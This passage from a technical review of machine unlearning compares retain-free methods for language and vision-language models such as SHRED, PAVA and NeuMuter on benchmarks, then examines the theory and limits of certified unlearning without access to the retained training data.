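| Original | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.503 |
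| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 0.500 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 0.499 |
| NPO, weaker setting | 0.114 | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| NPO, stronger setting | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.421 |

At the weaker settings, the two methods performed about equally. When both had to forget more, NPO ruined the model's writing, while UNDIAL made it worse without ruining it. That decline hardly showed in the question-answering tests. In a separate test on MUSE's news articles, UNDIAL kept utility above 0.4 through four successive requests, while utility under gradient ascent and NPO fell close to zero even with a retain loss.

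UNDIAL lowers the score of every token in the forget text, including words like "was" and "in" that the model needs everywhere else. Dong and colleagues therefore tried training only on nouns or named entities, which they identified with a grammar parser, and this gave a better balance between forgetting and writing quality. But this version applies no loss to the other words, so nothing prevents the model's predictions for them from changing.

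### SHRED's four stages

Hu and colleagues published SHRED in May 2026. It uses the model's own probabilities to choose which tokens to forget, and trains the model to leave its predictions for the others unchanged. The idea is that names, dates and other specific facts are harder to predict than the ordinary language around them. This should remain true, relatively speaking, even when a model has memorised the whole passage. SHRED works in four stages:

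1. Run the original model over each forget example and record its predictions. Leave out the opening tokens, such as the question or the first words of a document, because the model finds these hard to predict only for lack of context.
2. Rank the remaining positions by the probability of the token that actually occurs there. The lowest-ranked share P, by default half, become the forget positions.
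3. Build a target for each position. At a forget position, set the actual token's probability to zero and scale up the rest. Elsewhere, leave the original prediction unchanged. To save memory, keep only the K most probable tokens in each target.
4. Train a copy of the model to match the targets at all these positions, using a KL divergence.

In the Lisbon example, the probabilities 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 become 0, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The alternatives keep their proportions, so the model should give a plausible wrong answer. If the model must also fail to answer paraphrased questions, a second variant removes the most probable tokens that together account for 90% of the probability.

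Stage 4 of SHRED needs care when implemented from the paper, because the written formula compares the two models only on the K tokens in the target, which exclude the demoted token. Before training, the copy gives the three other cities probabilities of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. These already match the target, so the loss is zero and the model would learn nothing.

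The comparison has to include the demoted token, as it presumably did in the experiments. With that token included, the loss at this position is ln(1/0.30) = 1.20. The gradient on Lisbon's score equals Lisbon's current probability, so it shrinks as the model forgets.

Hu and colleagues varied P from 10% to 100% on TOFU. At 10%, the model kept most of its utility but forgot little. The best results came at 50% to 75%. At 100%, where SHRED is essentially UNDIAL, the balance between forgetting and utility was worse than at any lower setting, which supports leaving some tokens alone.

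### What SHRED preserves

The table compares SHRED with the original and retrained models. The forget score measures verbatim recall or knowledge of the forget set, and lower is better until it reaches the retrained model's level. Utility is retained knowledge for MUSE and MMLU accuracy for Hubble. For RWKU, a benchmark of facts about 200 famous people, utility combines several general tests on a scale of 0 to 100, and there is no retrained model.

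| Benchmark | Forget score: original | Retrained | SHRED | Utility: original | Retrained | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-News | 0.584 | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.389 |
| MUSE-Books | 0.594 | 0.289 | 0.237 | 0.669 | 0.745 | 0.519 |
| Hubble-YAGO | 1.000 | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.512 |
| Hubble-Gutenberg | 0.197 | 0.169 | 0.176 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.505 |
| RWKU | 80.1 | – | 27.7 | 63.5 | – | 56.5 |

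SHRED's forget score is close to the retrained model's wherever a retrained model is available for comparison. This is a large improvement over gradient ascent on Hubble-YAGO, where gradient ascent left verbatim recall at 0.394. On Hubble-Gutenberg, which tests passages from literature, gradient ascent got the same two scores as SHRED, and there was little to forget before unlearning.

Hu and colleagues say that SHRED preserves utility. The Hubble results support this for general knowledge, but the MUSE results don't support it for knowledge close to the forget set. The model kept 71% of the retrained model's score on news and 70% on books. Even so, no other method in the comparison kept more on books, not even those that trained on a retain set.

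The same loss occurs on TOFU, although it is not visible in the combined score. The table compares SHRED with the original and retrained models. "Knowledge" is the probability of the correct answer, and "wording" is how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Score | Original | Retrained | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other invented authors, knowledge | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Other invented authors, wording | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
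| Real authors, knowledge | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Real authors, wording | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| World facts, knowledge | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| World facts, wording | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Combined utility | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The model's knowledge of the invented authors it should have remembered fell by a quarter, while the combined score rose. Hu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on invented authors had displaced real knowledge, and that unlearning restored some of it. Their explanation is plausible, and the gain may be welcome. But the retrained model also lacks this knowledge, so by the usual standard the gain also departs from what unlearning should produce.

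The combined score is hard to interpret. The paper reports a score of 0.66 for SHRED in this breakdown but 0.637 in its main results. It describes the score as a harmonic mean, which is very sensitive to low values, but the harmonic mean of the six scores above is 0.09 for the original model and 0.33 for SHRED. The plain average falls from 0.645 for the original model to 0.612 for SHRED. Practitioners should look at the separate scores, starting with the knowledge closest to the forget set.

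The pattern makes sense because the positions SHRED protects are in the forget examples. They contain grammar, common phrases and perhaps a few predictable facts, so training on them can keep the model fluent, but they contain nothing about the other authors or news stories.

Choosing tokens by rank can also preserve information the model should forget. One invented author was born on June 9, 1951. After SHRED, the model gave March 25, 1951, whereas the retrained model gave August 12, 1971. Hu and colleagues count the first answer as forgotten, but its year is correct. If the year was among the more predictable half of the answer's tokens, SHRED would have trained the model to keep it. Checking which tokens stage 2 selects would be worthwhile for short answers that contain several private facts.

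### Relearning, repeated requests and training costs

A relearning test suggests that SHRED removes more of the underlying knowledge than the older methods do. Hu and colleagues took models that had unlearned 400 TOFU questions and fine-tuned them on 40 of these for 200 steps. The average probability of the correct answers to the forget questions then rose as follows:

| Model | Rise |
|---|---|
| Retrained | +0.05 |
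| SHRED | +0.15 |
| NPO | +0.47 |
| RMU | +0.67 |

The retrained model's rise comes from the 40 examples alone. SHRED's rise is three times as large, so some of the old knowledge was still there. Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a model was trained on a given text, also found traces. The retrained model scores 0 on this test, and a negative score means the text is still detectable. SHRED moved the score from −99.8 to −12.2 on MUSE-News, but only from −57.5 to −37.9 on MUSE-Books.

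Over three successive rounds of unlearning requests on TOFU, in which the forget set grew from 1% to 5% and then 10% of the authors, SHRED's utility fell by 0.08, compared with about 0.15 for NPO and RMU. However, each round trained again on the earlier forget examples, which an organisation may no longer hold if it has already honoured those requests.

Training for too long seems to do little harm. On TOFU, utility stayed within 0.02 of its plateau for tens of thousands of extra steps. This matters because the practitioner has no retain set to help decide when to stop.

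But SHRED is slow. A run on a 1-billion-parameter model took two to four hours on one processor. It needed about 10,000 steps of two examples each, or 50 passes through TOFU's 400 forget questions. Runs on 8-billion-parameter models took 16 to 36 hours. Larger batches would make better use of the hardware, but they damaged utility more. Storing the optimiser's internal numbers in 8 bits halved the memory needed and roughly doubled the speed without affecting the results.

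Low-rank adapters, the usual way to train with fewer computing resources, made the model forget roughly as much as full fine-tuning did, but utility settled around eight points lower. Hu and colleagues suspect that a small adapter can't represent the changes needed to keep so many predictions the same. The result comes from one adapter size on one benchmark, so a practitioner without the resources for full fine-tuning could still try larger adapters.

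### Facts and whole subjects

SHRED is a poor choice for removing a whole field of knowledge. Hu and colleagues tried it on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that comes with a set of documents to forget. Accuracy fell by only three to five points unless they used settings that also caused a large drop in the model's MMLU score.

They think the documents are the cause. A keyword from the correct answer appeared in the documents for only 46.1% of the questions, and most of these matches seemed accidental. For example, one question was about special characters in passwords, and the matching document merely contained the word "specially". Of five matches they inspected, one reflected real overlap in content. They therefore estimate that the model could have learned the answers to 10% to 15% of the questions from the documents.

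Five matches are too few for a reliable estimate. The biology part of WMDP would be a better test of the explanation, because 92.9% of its answers contain a keyword that appears in the documents, but no results are reported for it.

Whatever the exact figure, a method that works by demoting particular tokens can only remove what those tokens express. Radić and colleagues make a related theoretical argument that forget-only unlearning needs memorisation. To remove a field of knowledge, a practitioner needs forget examples that cover it, or a broader method such as RMU with general-domain text to limit the damage.

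### Restricting changes to a few layers

Freezing most of the model is another way to limit damage. *Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that answer questions about images. The aim is to make the model forget private facts about a person, such as where they live, when a user shows it that person's photograph. The method, PAVA, first finds the layers that connect the face to the facts.

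The researchers use causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model. In the first, the model is given the right photograph and answers correctly. In the second, it is given someone else's photograph and no longer answers correctly. The third is the same as the second, except that the researchers replace one component's internal numbers with those from the first run. If the correct answer becomes much more probable again, that component carried information about the person's identity.

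In LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, restoring the feed-forward parts of layers 7 to 12 had the strongest effect when questions identified the person by photograph. When questions gave the person's name instead, the important layers were 0 to 5.

Because a component can carry information without storing it, Ko and colleagues tested for storage by copying weights from the model that had learned the identities into one that hadn't. Copying only the feed-forward weights restored about 80% of what copying both the feed-forward and attention weights restored, while copying only the attention weights restored 58%. A comparison of gradients also indicated that changing the feed-forward layers would interfere less with ordinary vision than changes elsewhere.

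PAVA then trains low-rank adapters on the feed-forward parts of the highest-ranked quarter of the layers, using NPO as the forget loss. To protect the model's vision, Ko and colleagues write questions about the forget photographs that are unrelated to identity, such as the colour of the person's hair, and train the model to keep giving its original answers. These answers take the place of retain examples, as the untouched tokens do in SHRED.

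The main test was to make a model forget 5% of the invented people in MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark that includes their photographs. The table shows the percentage of answers that revealed a correct fact. Gradient difference, the KL method and MANU, which prunes neurons, used retain data.

| Method | Retain data | LLaVA-1.5: forget | LLaVA-1.5: retain | Qwen2.5-VL: forget | Qwen2.5-VL: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
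| Original model | – | 72.0 | 71.1 | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 44.0 | 66.5 | 54.0 | 87.9 |
| KL | Yes | 52.0 | 67.6 | 72.0 | 83.7 |
| MANU | Yes | 50.0 | 62.9 | 46.0 | 45.7 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 36.0 | 51.8 | 40.0 | 61.2 |
| NPO | No | 54.0 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| PAVA | No | 46.0 | 63.5 | 36.0 | 74.9 |

PAVA balances forgetting and retention better than the other two methods that use no retain data. On Qwen2.5-VL, it forgot much more than gradient difference but lost 13 points more of the knowledge it should have kept. On LLaVA-1.5, gradient difference was slightly better on both counts, but that difference may be noise. Every result comes from a single run, and the forget scores move in steps of two points, as they would with only 50 questions.

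In the other experiments, retain data gave a clearer advantage. With 10% of the people to forget, gradient difference produced more forgetting and better retention than PAVA on each model. On Qwen2.5-VL, PAVA lowered the share of correct answers about the forgotten people only from 89% to 73%, while gradient difference lowered it to 66%. On a newer model, Qwen3-VL, the two methods produced equal forgetting, but gradient difference kept 84.2% of answers about other people correct, compared with 75.1% for PAVA. PAVA is a reasonable choice when retain data are unavailable and the forget request is small, but it doesn't make retain data unnecessary.

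The choice of layers accounts for much of PAVA's benefit. On Qwen2.5-VL, restricting NPO to the selected layers lowered correct answers about forgotten people from 60% to 50% while slightly improving retention. Adding the questions about the photographs lowered correct answers further, to 36%, but also reduced retention by two points. When Ko and colleagues trained the same number of randomly chosen feed-forward layers instead, correct answers fell below 1% for everyone, including the people the model should have remembered.

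The choice of layers seems to depend more on the model than on the people to be forgotten. Ko and colleagues repeated the tracing on Qwen2.5-VL with four other groups of 25 people. Three groups gave the same seven layers as the original forget set, and the fourth differed by one layer. A model's owner could therefore trace it once and reuse the result for later requests.

PAVA also resisted relearning. After brief training on some of the forgotten people, correct answers about the others rose by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 4.7 for gradient difference, 8.7 for NPO and 19.7 for gradient ascent.

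Someone using PAVA to answer a deletion request needs to run it twice, once for the person's face and once for their name. The results above are for questions asked with a photograph. The model processes names in different layers, so even if it no longer links a face to an address, it may still give the address when a user types the name.

Ko and colleagues applied the two removals to LLaVA-1.5, first for names and then for photographs. In the second step, accuracy on questions about photographs of the people to be forgotten fell from 72% to 38%, and accuracy on those about photographs of other people fell from 69% to 59%. Answers to questions that named people to be retained were almost unchanged. When they instead trained the whole language model in both steps, it barely forgot the photographs and lost half its accuracy on the questions that named people to be retained.

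### Turning down individual neurons

NeuMuter, by Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, makes an even narrower change. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed list of numbers to the layer's output, multiplied by how strongly the neuron is active. NeuMuter multiplies this contribution again by a mask value between 0 and 1, and trains only the masks. The training has three aims:

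- raise the loss on the forget set;
- keep the model's predictions unchanged on altered copies of the forget text;
- leave as many neurons as possible untouched.

The altered copies come from BERT, a smaller language model that replaces some of the words at random. They have roughly the same grammar and style as the forget text but not its details, so they help spare neurons that the model needs for language in general. Because NeuMuter uses this generated text, it is retain-free but not strictly forget-only.

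After training, only the neurons with the lowest mask values, about 1% of the total, keep their masks. The others return to full strength. Although the forget loss is a form of gradient ascent, the damage is limited because a mask can only weaken a neuron.

Hou and colleagues tested NeuMuter on GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, mostly by removing 32 memorised passages. Accuracy on classification tasks fell by 0.42% on the smallest model and 0.1% on the largest. With 256 passages to forget, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 1.01%. They also report better forget quality than the standard methods with a small Phi model on TOFU. They didn't test Llama 2 or Llama 3, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger models.

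If an owner releases the model's weights with the masks as a separate component, anyone could remove the masks and restore the original model. Multiplying each mask value into the neuron's outgoing weights gives the same outputs without a removable part. But only a mask value of exactly zero erases the pattern in those weights. A value of 0.2, for example, makes the weights smaller but keeps their pattern, so brief training might restore them.

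NeuMuter and PAVA locate the relevant knowledge in different places. In the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, turning down the selected neurons in the first 10 layers reduced memorisation by only 2.26%, compared with 55.03% in later layers. PAVA works on early and middle layers. Neither result is a general guide to where memories are stored, because the models differ and so do the tasks of reciting a passage word for word and recalling a fact about a face. A practitioner therefore has to locate the knowledge again for each model and each type of content. The collapse after Ko and colleagues trained randomly chosen layers suggests that choosing the wrong layers can do more damage than training the whole model.

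## What can be guaranteed without the retain data

The evidence for forget-only methods so far consists of benchmark scores, which cover only the questions in the benchmark. Certified unlearning aims for a mathematical guarantee that no test can reliably distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one. For simple models, such guarantees are possible without the retain set if the owner saved the right statistics. With only the model and the forget set, no method can give a useful guarantee for every dataset unless training stored extra information in the model.

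### What a certificate promises

The usual definition comes from Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*. It compares probability distributions, because a certified algorithm adds random noise and so produces a different model on each run. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R the rest. A(D) is the model trained on D, S(D) is a set of statistics about D, and U is the unlearning algorithm. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

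Pr[U(F, A(D), S(D)) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(∅, A(R), S(R)) ∈ T] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. The symbol ∅ stands for an empty request, which puts the retrained model through the same noise-adding step.

T can represent any property someone might test for, such as giving a certain address when asked. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so if 10% of retrained models have the property, at most 16.5% of unlearned models can have it, plus δ. Ignoring δ, an investigator who starts with even odds on whether a model was unlearned or retrained can become at most 62% sure that it was unlearned.

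The definition does not require the model to be useful. An algorithm that ignores its inputs and always returns the same useless model satisfies it perfectly, so the model's utility must be checked separately from the certificate.

### Where the retain data enter

Many certified methods use a Newton step, which approximates the loss around the current parameters by a quadratic function and moves to that function's minimum. To approach the retrained model, the step requires the gradient of the retain loss and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature.

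The gradient doesn't require retain data. At the end of successful training, the gradients of the forget and retain losses add up to zero, so each is the negative of the other. With losses summed over examples, the update is

new parameters = w + H⁻¹g

where w is the trained model's parameters, g is the gradient of the forget loss and H is the Hessian of the retain loss. Only H requires the retain data.

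Suppose a model predicts y = wx and minimises half the squared error. The retained points (x, y) are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the point to forget is (1, 4). Training on all three gives w = 1.5. The forget gradient is 1 × (1.5 − 4) = −2.5, and the retain Hessian is 1² + 2² = 5. The step gives 1.5 − 2.5/5 = 1, exactly the result of retraining. Guessing a Hessian of 10 would instead give 1.25, which removes only half of the point's influence, and guessing 4 would overshoot to 0.875.

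In linear regression the Hessian depends only on the inputs, and is the same kind of matrix as the saved Gram matrices. With other losses the curvature changes as the parameters move, so an exact Hessian still leaves some error. Sekhari and colleagues proved that this error is at most

2γL²m² ÷ (α³n²)

for n training examples and m to forget. Here L is the largest possible gradient of the loss on an example, α is the smallest curvature, and γ limits how quickly the Hessian can change. Forgetting ten times as many examples makes the limit a hundred times larger.

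### The price in noise

Noise hides whatever error is left. If the unlearned parameters are certain to lie within a distance Δ of the retrained ones, adding Gaussian noise to every parameter gives the certificate. The standard deviation of the noise is

σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) ÷ ε

At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7Δ, so raising Δ from 0.01 to 0.05 raises σ from about 0.10 to 0.48. In the regression example, the guess of 4 left an error of 0.125. Hiding that error would require a σ of 1.2, which is larger than the parameter.

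The noise also accumulates across parameters. For d parameters, the typical length of the noise vector is σ√d. With 512 parameters and Δ = 0.05, that is about 11, or more than 200 times the error the noise hides. A certified method without the retain data therefore needs a good estimate of the Hessian and a proven limit on its error.

### Estimating the Hessian from the forget set

Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, estimate the retain Hessian using only the trained model and the forget set:

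1. Move the model's parameters by a small random vector v and measure how much the loss changes. Repeat this hundreds of times.
2. For each v, write the change in retain loss as −g·v + ½vᵀHv, where H is unknown.
3. Replace the change in retain loss, which nobody can measure without the data, with the change in forget loss.
4. Find the matrix H that fits all these equations best, allowing only matrices with no negative curvature.

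They justify step 3 by noting that both changes approach zero as v does. But the curvature term approaches zero faster, so the replacement can have a small absolute error and still give the wrong curvature.

For a random move v, the change in forget loss is about g·v + ½vᵀH_Fv, where H_F is the Hessian of the forget set. Since v and −v are equally likely, the terms containing g cancel over many moves, and the best-fitting matrix is H_F. The method therefore tends towards using the forget set's curvature for the retain set, after adjusting for the number of examples. This is reasonable when the forget set is a random sample, as in the paper's experiments, but riskier when it consists of one person's records.

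The experiments used linear classifiers on features from a pretrained image network, ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, with a random 10% of the training images to forget, test accuracy was 70%, compared with 72% after retraining and about 52% for gradient ascent. The gap to retraining depended heavily on the size of the request and the number of random moves:

| Share forgotten | Random moves | Gap in test accuracy (points) |
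|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0 |
| 10% | 250 | 15 |
| 10% | 500 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 15% | 500 | 14 |

ResNet-18 normally produces 512 features, which would give the Hessian about 131,000 separate entries. A thousand measurements can't determine all of them, so the result must also depend on the constraint and on how the solver searches.

This forget-only method looks promising in practice for small classifiers, but its theoretical guarantee doesn't hold. Ahmed and colleagues bound the size of the retain loss gradient after unlearning, which would be zero at the retrained model. For squared error γ is zero, so their bound is also zero, however wrong the estimated Hessian is. The regression example contradicts this, because a guess of 10 left the model at 1.25, where the retain gradient is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. The proof reuses a result by Guo and colleagues for the exact Hessian and omits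 the error from estimating it. Ahmed and colleagues also don't state an (ε, δ) guarantee, which would require noise scaled to a valid bound.

### Computing the Hessian on surrogate data

Surrogate data offer a more direct route, since the Hessian can be computed on them. In *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the Hessian of the surrogate data as an estimate for the full training set, subtract the forget set's contribution, take a Newton step and add noise. Their theorem relates the error to the total variation (TV) distance between the surrogate and training distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

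When the surrogate and the original training set both contain n examples, the error limit is

Δ = 2γL²m²/(α³n²) + 2mnβ × TV × ‖g‖ ÷ (nα − mβ)²

where β is the largest curvature and ‖g‖ is the length of the average forget gradient. (The theorem as printed has L where the appendix has L²; the square is correct.) The forget set must be smaller than α/β of the training data. The part of Δ without TV is Sekhari and colleagues' limit for an exact Hessian, and the rest is the price of using a surrogate.

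For an illustration, take α = 0.5, let β, γ, L and ‖g‖ all equal 1, and forget 1% of the data:

| Source of the Hessian | TV | Δ | σ at ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.016 |
| Close surrogate | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Distant surrogate | 0.58 | 0.050 | 0.48 |

Even the close surrogate needs six times as much noise as the original data. The full theorem also adds a penalty when the surrogate is smaller than the original set, because one step in the proof weights the surrogate's average Hessian by the surrogate's size. If the original set's size is known, using it instead avoids the penalty, although a small surrogate still gives a less reliable average. The proof leaves out this sampling error by assuming that both sets are very large.

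### Measuring distance to data nobody has

The certificate depends on TV, which nobody can calculate exactly without the original data. Basaran and colleagues bound it with the inequality TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), where KL is the KL divergence of the surrogate distribution from the original one. If KL is 0.01, TV is at most 0.10; if KL is 0.41, TV is at most 0.58. They estimate KL in two parts.

The divergence estimate has two parts. The first covers how labels depend on inputs. The method trains a second classifier on the surrogate data and compares the probabilities that this classifier and the original give to the surrogate's labels. The second part covers the inputs themselves and requires samples that resemble the lost training data. To generate them, the method starts with random inputs and adjusts them over 4,000 steps to raise the original classifier's overall scores, adding some noise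 at each step. Another network then learns to give high values to surrogate inputs and low values to generated ones. The estimated divergence is larger when this network separates the two more easily.

Neither stage of the input estimate gives a safe upper limit. A classifier's probabilities stay the same if the scores of all classes rise by the same amount for a given input, so training on labels alone doesn't determine which inputs should score highly overall. An imperfect separating network tends to underestimate the divergence, which leads to too little noise and invalidates the certificate.

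In tests by Basaran and colleagues, the estimated error limits were close to the reference values but sometimes fell below them. On Stanford Dogs, which contains photographs of 120 breeds, the estimates for three surrogates were 0.51, 0.41 and 0.31, against reference values of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.25. The second estimate was below its reference value, so using it would have added too little noise. They acknowledge that approximating the distance can weaken the guarantee.

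### What the surrogate experiments tested

Basaran and colleagues split image datasets into an original part and a surrogate part with different mixes of classes, then unlearned 10% of the original part. With the most uneven split of Stanford Dogs, accuracy on the forget set was 84.6% before unlearning, 75.6% after retraining and 73.6% after unlearning with the surrogate. Test accuracy was 73.7% after retraining and 72.2% after unlearning with the surrogate. They also used the handwritten-digit datasets MNIST and USPS as surrogates for each other. Test accuracy was at most 0.9 points lower than when they computed the Hessian on the original data.

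These results support the Newton step, but not the certificate. The appendix gives the privacy settings as ε = 5e^3, presumably 5,000, and δ = 1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so with δ = 1 every algorithm satisfies the definition, including one that does nothing. If the paper reports these settings correctly, the noise was also tiny, since the formula gives σ = 0.00007 for Δ = 0.49, whereas ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 would require σ = 4.7. The good accuracies therefore don't show how a model would perform with a meaningful certificate.

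Another problem is that Basaran and colleagues set the theorem's constants by hand. They use α = 1.01 for the loss's smallest curvature and β = 1 for its largest, which is impossible because the smallest can't exceed the largest. A more cautious value for α would be 0.01, the curvature that their regularisation penalty guarantees. The theorem would then cover only requests to delete less than 1% of the data, which excludes the 10% requests in the experiments. Even for a 0.1% request, with the other constants at 1, the limit for an exact Hessian would be 2 and σ would be about 19. A certificate needs constants derived from the model and data, because convenient values can change the required noise by orders of magnitude.

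### Why the model and forget set are not enough

A better estimator can't remove the need for information about the retained data. Radić and colleagues prove that some datasets give a forget-only algorithm identical inputs but require very different results.

They measure closeness with Rényi divergence, which for distributions P and Q is

D(P‖Q) = 1/(a − 1) × log of the average over Q of (P/Q)^a

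for a chosen order a greater than 1. An algorithm satisfies their definition if the divergence between the unlearned and retrained models, in both directions, is at most ε for every dataset and every request up to a given size. This implies an (ε′, δ) certificate for a suitable ε′. To rule out useless algorithms that always return the same model, they also require an empty request to leave the model close to where it was.

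Their simplest example is a learner that places a threshold at the leftmost positive example on a line. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 3, 4 and 90, and another at 3, 80 and 90. Both produce a threshold of 3. Retraining without the example at 3 gives a threshold of 4 for the first dataset and 80 for the second. A forget-only algorithm receives the same model and the same forget set in both cases, so its output must have the same distribution, which can't be close to both 4 and 80.

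The size of the conflict follows from one inequality. At order 2, if the divergence of P from Q is at most ε, then P gives any event at most e^(ε/2) times the square root of the probability that Q gives it. Suppose an empty request keeps the threshold within 30 of its starting point with 99% probability. After retraining on the first dataset, the output then falls more than 30 away from 4 with at most 1% probability, so the unlearned output can do so with probability at most e^(ε/2) × √0.01. The same holds for the second dataset and 80. No output is within 30 of both, so at least one of these two probabilities must be a half or more:

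e^(ε/2) × 0.1 ≥ 0.5, which gives ε ≥ 2 ln 5 ≈ 3.2

If the probability that the empty request keeps the threshold in place rises to 99.99%, the same calculation gives ε ≥ 7.8. More noise could lower ε, but it would also make the model less accurate when there is nothing to forget.

For some learners, the conflict can be arbitrarily large. A hard-margin support vector machine finds the shortest vector w for which w·x is at least 1 for every positive example x and at most −1 for every negative one. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1), and another has positive examples at (0.1, 0) and (0.1, −0.1). Both give w = (10, 0). Retraining without (0.1, 0) gives (5, 5) for the first and (5, −5) for the second, which are 10 apart. Dividing all the coordinates by ten increases the distance to 100, and this scaling can be repeated indefinitely. Therefore, no forget-only algorithm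 with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise can give this learner a finite ε that holds for every dataset, even when deleting one example.

### How much the model would have to remember

Forget-only unlearning can still work if the trained model contains the information that the retain data would have supplied. Radić and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the model must contain, measured as mutual information, which is how much knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the dataset. The bound is the sum of the new information revealed by each possible deletion, minus an allowance for imperfect unlearning.

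The threshold learner shows why the amounts add up. Someone with the model could ask the unlearning algorithm to delete the leftmost positive example, then make separate requests to delete the leftmost two, the leftmost three, and so on. Each answer reveals the position of the next positive example. The request contains the deleted examples but not the next one, so its position must have been stored in the model.

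Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each equally likely to be at any of 1,024 positions in its own section of the line. The ordinary threshold carries 10 bits about them. Exactly supporting every request to delete up to 500 examples would require at least 5,000 bits. If the unlearned threshold is allowed to be wrong a tenth of the time, the minimum is still about 4,270 bits. One number from the original range of thresholds can't hold that much, so the learner would need a different kind of output.

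Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to ordinary regression, connects this result to the Newton step. Suppose a model has one coefficient per hospital, and each hospital contributes C examples labelled +1 and C labelled −1. The labels cancel, so every coefficient is zero whatever C is. With a penalty of 1, deleting one +1 example from a hospital should change its coefficient to −1/(2C), which is −0.5 if C is 1, −0.25 if C is 2 and −0.17 if C is 3. Calculating the new coefficient therefore requires 2C, the Hessian of the retained data. This can't be calculated from the forget set, which has a curvature of 1 in all three cases.

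The loss in this example is strongly convex, so it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. This makes a Newton step reliable when the Hessian is available, but strong convexity alone isn't enough to determine the Hessian.

These results don't rule out forget-only unlearning for a particular dataset, because the guarantee they consider must cover all datasets. They also don't apply to weaker goals, such as failing to answer certain questions, which is the goal of SHRED and FLAT. A large neural network may already have memorised enough information to support some deletions. It's an open question whether an algorithm could retrieve that information and use it for a certificate. Radić and colleagues haven't calculated their limits for modern architectures.

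### Storing statistics in place of the dataset

The definition by Sekhari and colleagues allows for a remedy because the unlearning algorithm receives statistics as well as the model and the forget set. For a Newton step, the owner saves the Hessian of the full training loss and, when a request arrives, subtracts the forget set's Hessian to get the exact retain Hessian. In the hospital example, the saved curvature is 2C + 1. Subtracting the deleted example's contribution of 1 leaves 2C, and the step gives the correct coefficient of −1/(2C). This method provides certified unlearning without using any retained examples.

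Sekhari and colleagues also measured how much an algorithm can forget by its deletion capacity, which *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) restates as the largest number of deletions that keeps the expected loss on new data within a chosen margin of the best possible. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) explains that this capacity has an upper limit even for algorithms that can use all the retained data. Saved statistics therefore can't support unlimited deletions.

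With their method, capacity is inversely proportional to d^(1/4), where d is the number of parameters, so it is ten times smaller with 100 million parameters than with 10,000. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) proves that capacity need not fall with d when the deletions are typical of the training data, but its method needs the retained data to minimise the loss again.

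If the owner trains the model with differential privacy, unlearning needs neither data nor statistics. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single example affects the model much, and the unlearning algorithm can then return the model unchanged. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because when training barely depends on any one example, deleting that example can't require a very different model. But the protection weakens as the number of deletions grows, and the noise makes the model less accurate even if nobody ever asks for a deletion. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) determines exactly how the deletion capacity of this approach scales. It falls faster with d than the capacity of methods designed for unlearning.

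### What a practitioner may claim

For a large language model, the conditions behind the Newton-step certificates fail:

| Condition | Why the proof needs it | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | Gives one best model and a Hessian that can be inverted | Many parameter settings fit equally well, and some directions have zero or negative curvature |
| Training has reached the minimum | Lets the forget gradient replace the retain gradient | Developers usually stop earlier, so the two gradients don't cancel |
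| Known limits on gradients and curvature | Determine Δ and therefore the noise | Nobody has useful limits that hold for all parameter values |
| A manageable Hessian | The step has to invert it | 8 billion parameters give 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, or 128 exabytes at two bytes each |

Computation is also prohibitive. According to *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, the method of Sekhari and colleagues takes time at least proportional to nd² + d^2.38. For a million examples (n) and 8 billion parameters (d), this is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than a thousand times the number needed to train such a model on a trillion tokens.

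One way to satisfy the conditions is to restrict what training can change. Ahmed et al. and Basaran et al. both tested mixed-linear networks, which keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a linear approximation of how its outputs respond to parameter changes, so the loss is convex. When Basaran et al. removed one class from a model trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on that class was 5.1% using a surrogate and 4.2% using the original data. A certificate for such a model would cover only the part trained on the owner's data. If the forget set was also used to pretrain the fixed network, its influence there would remain.

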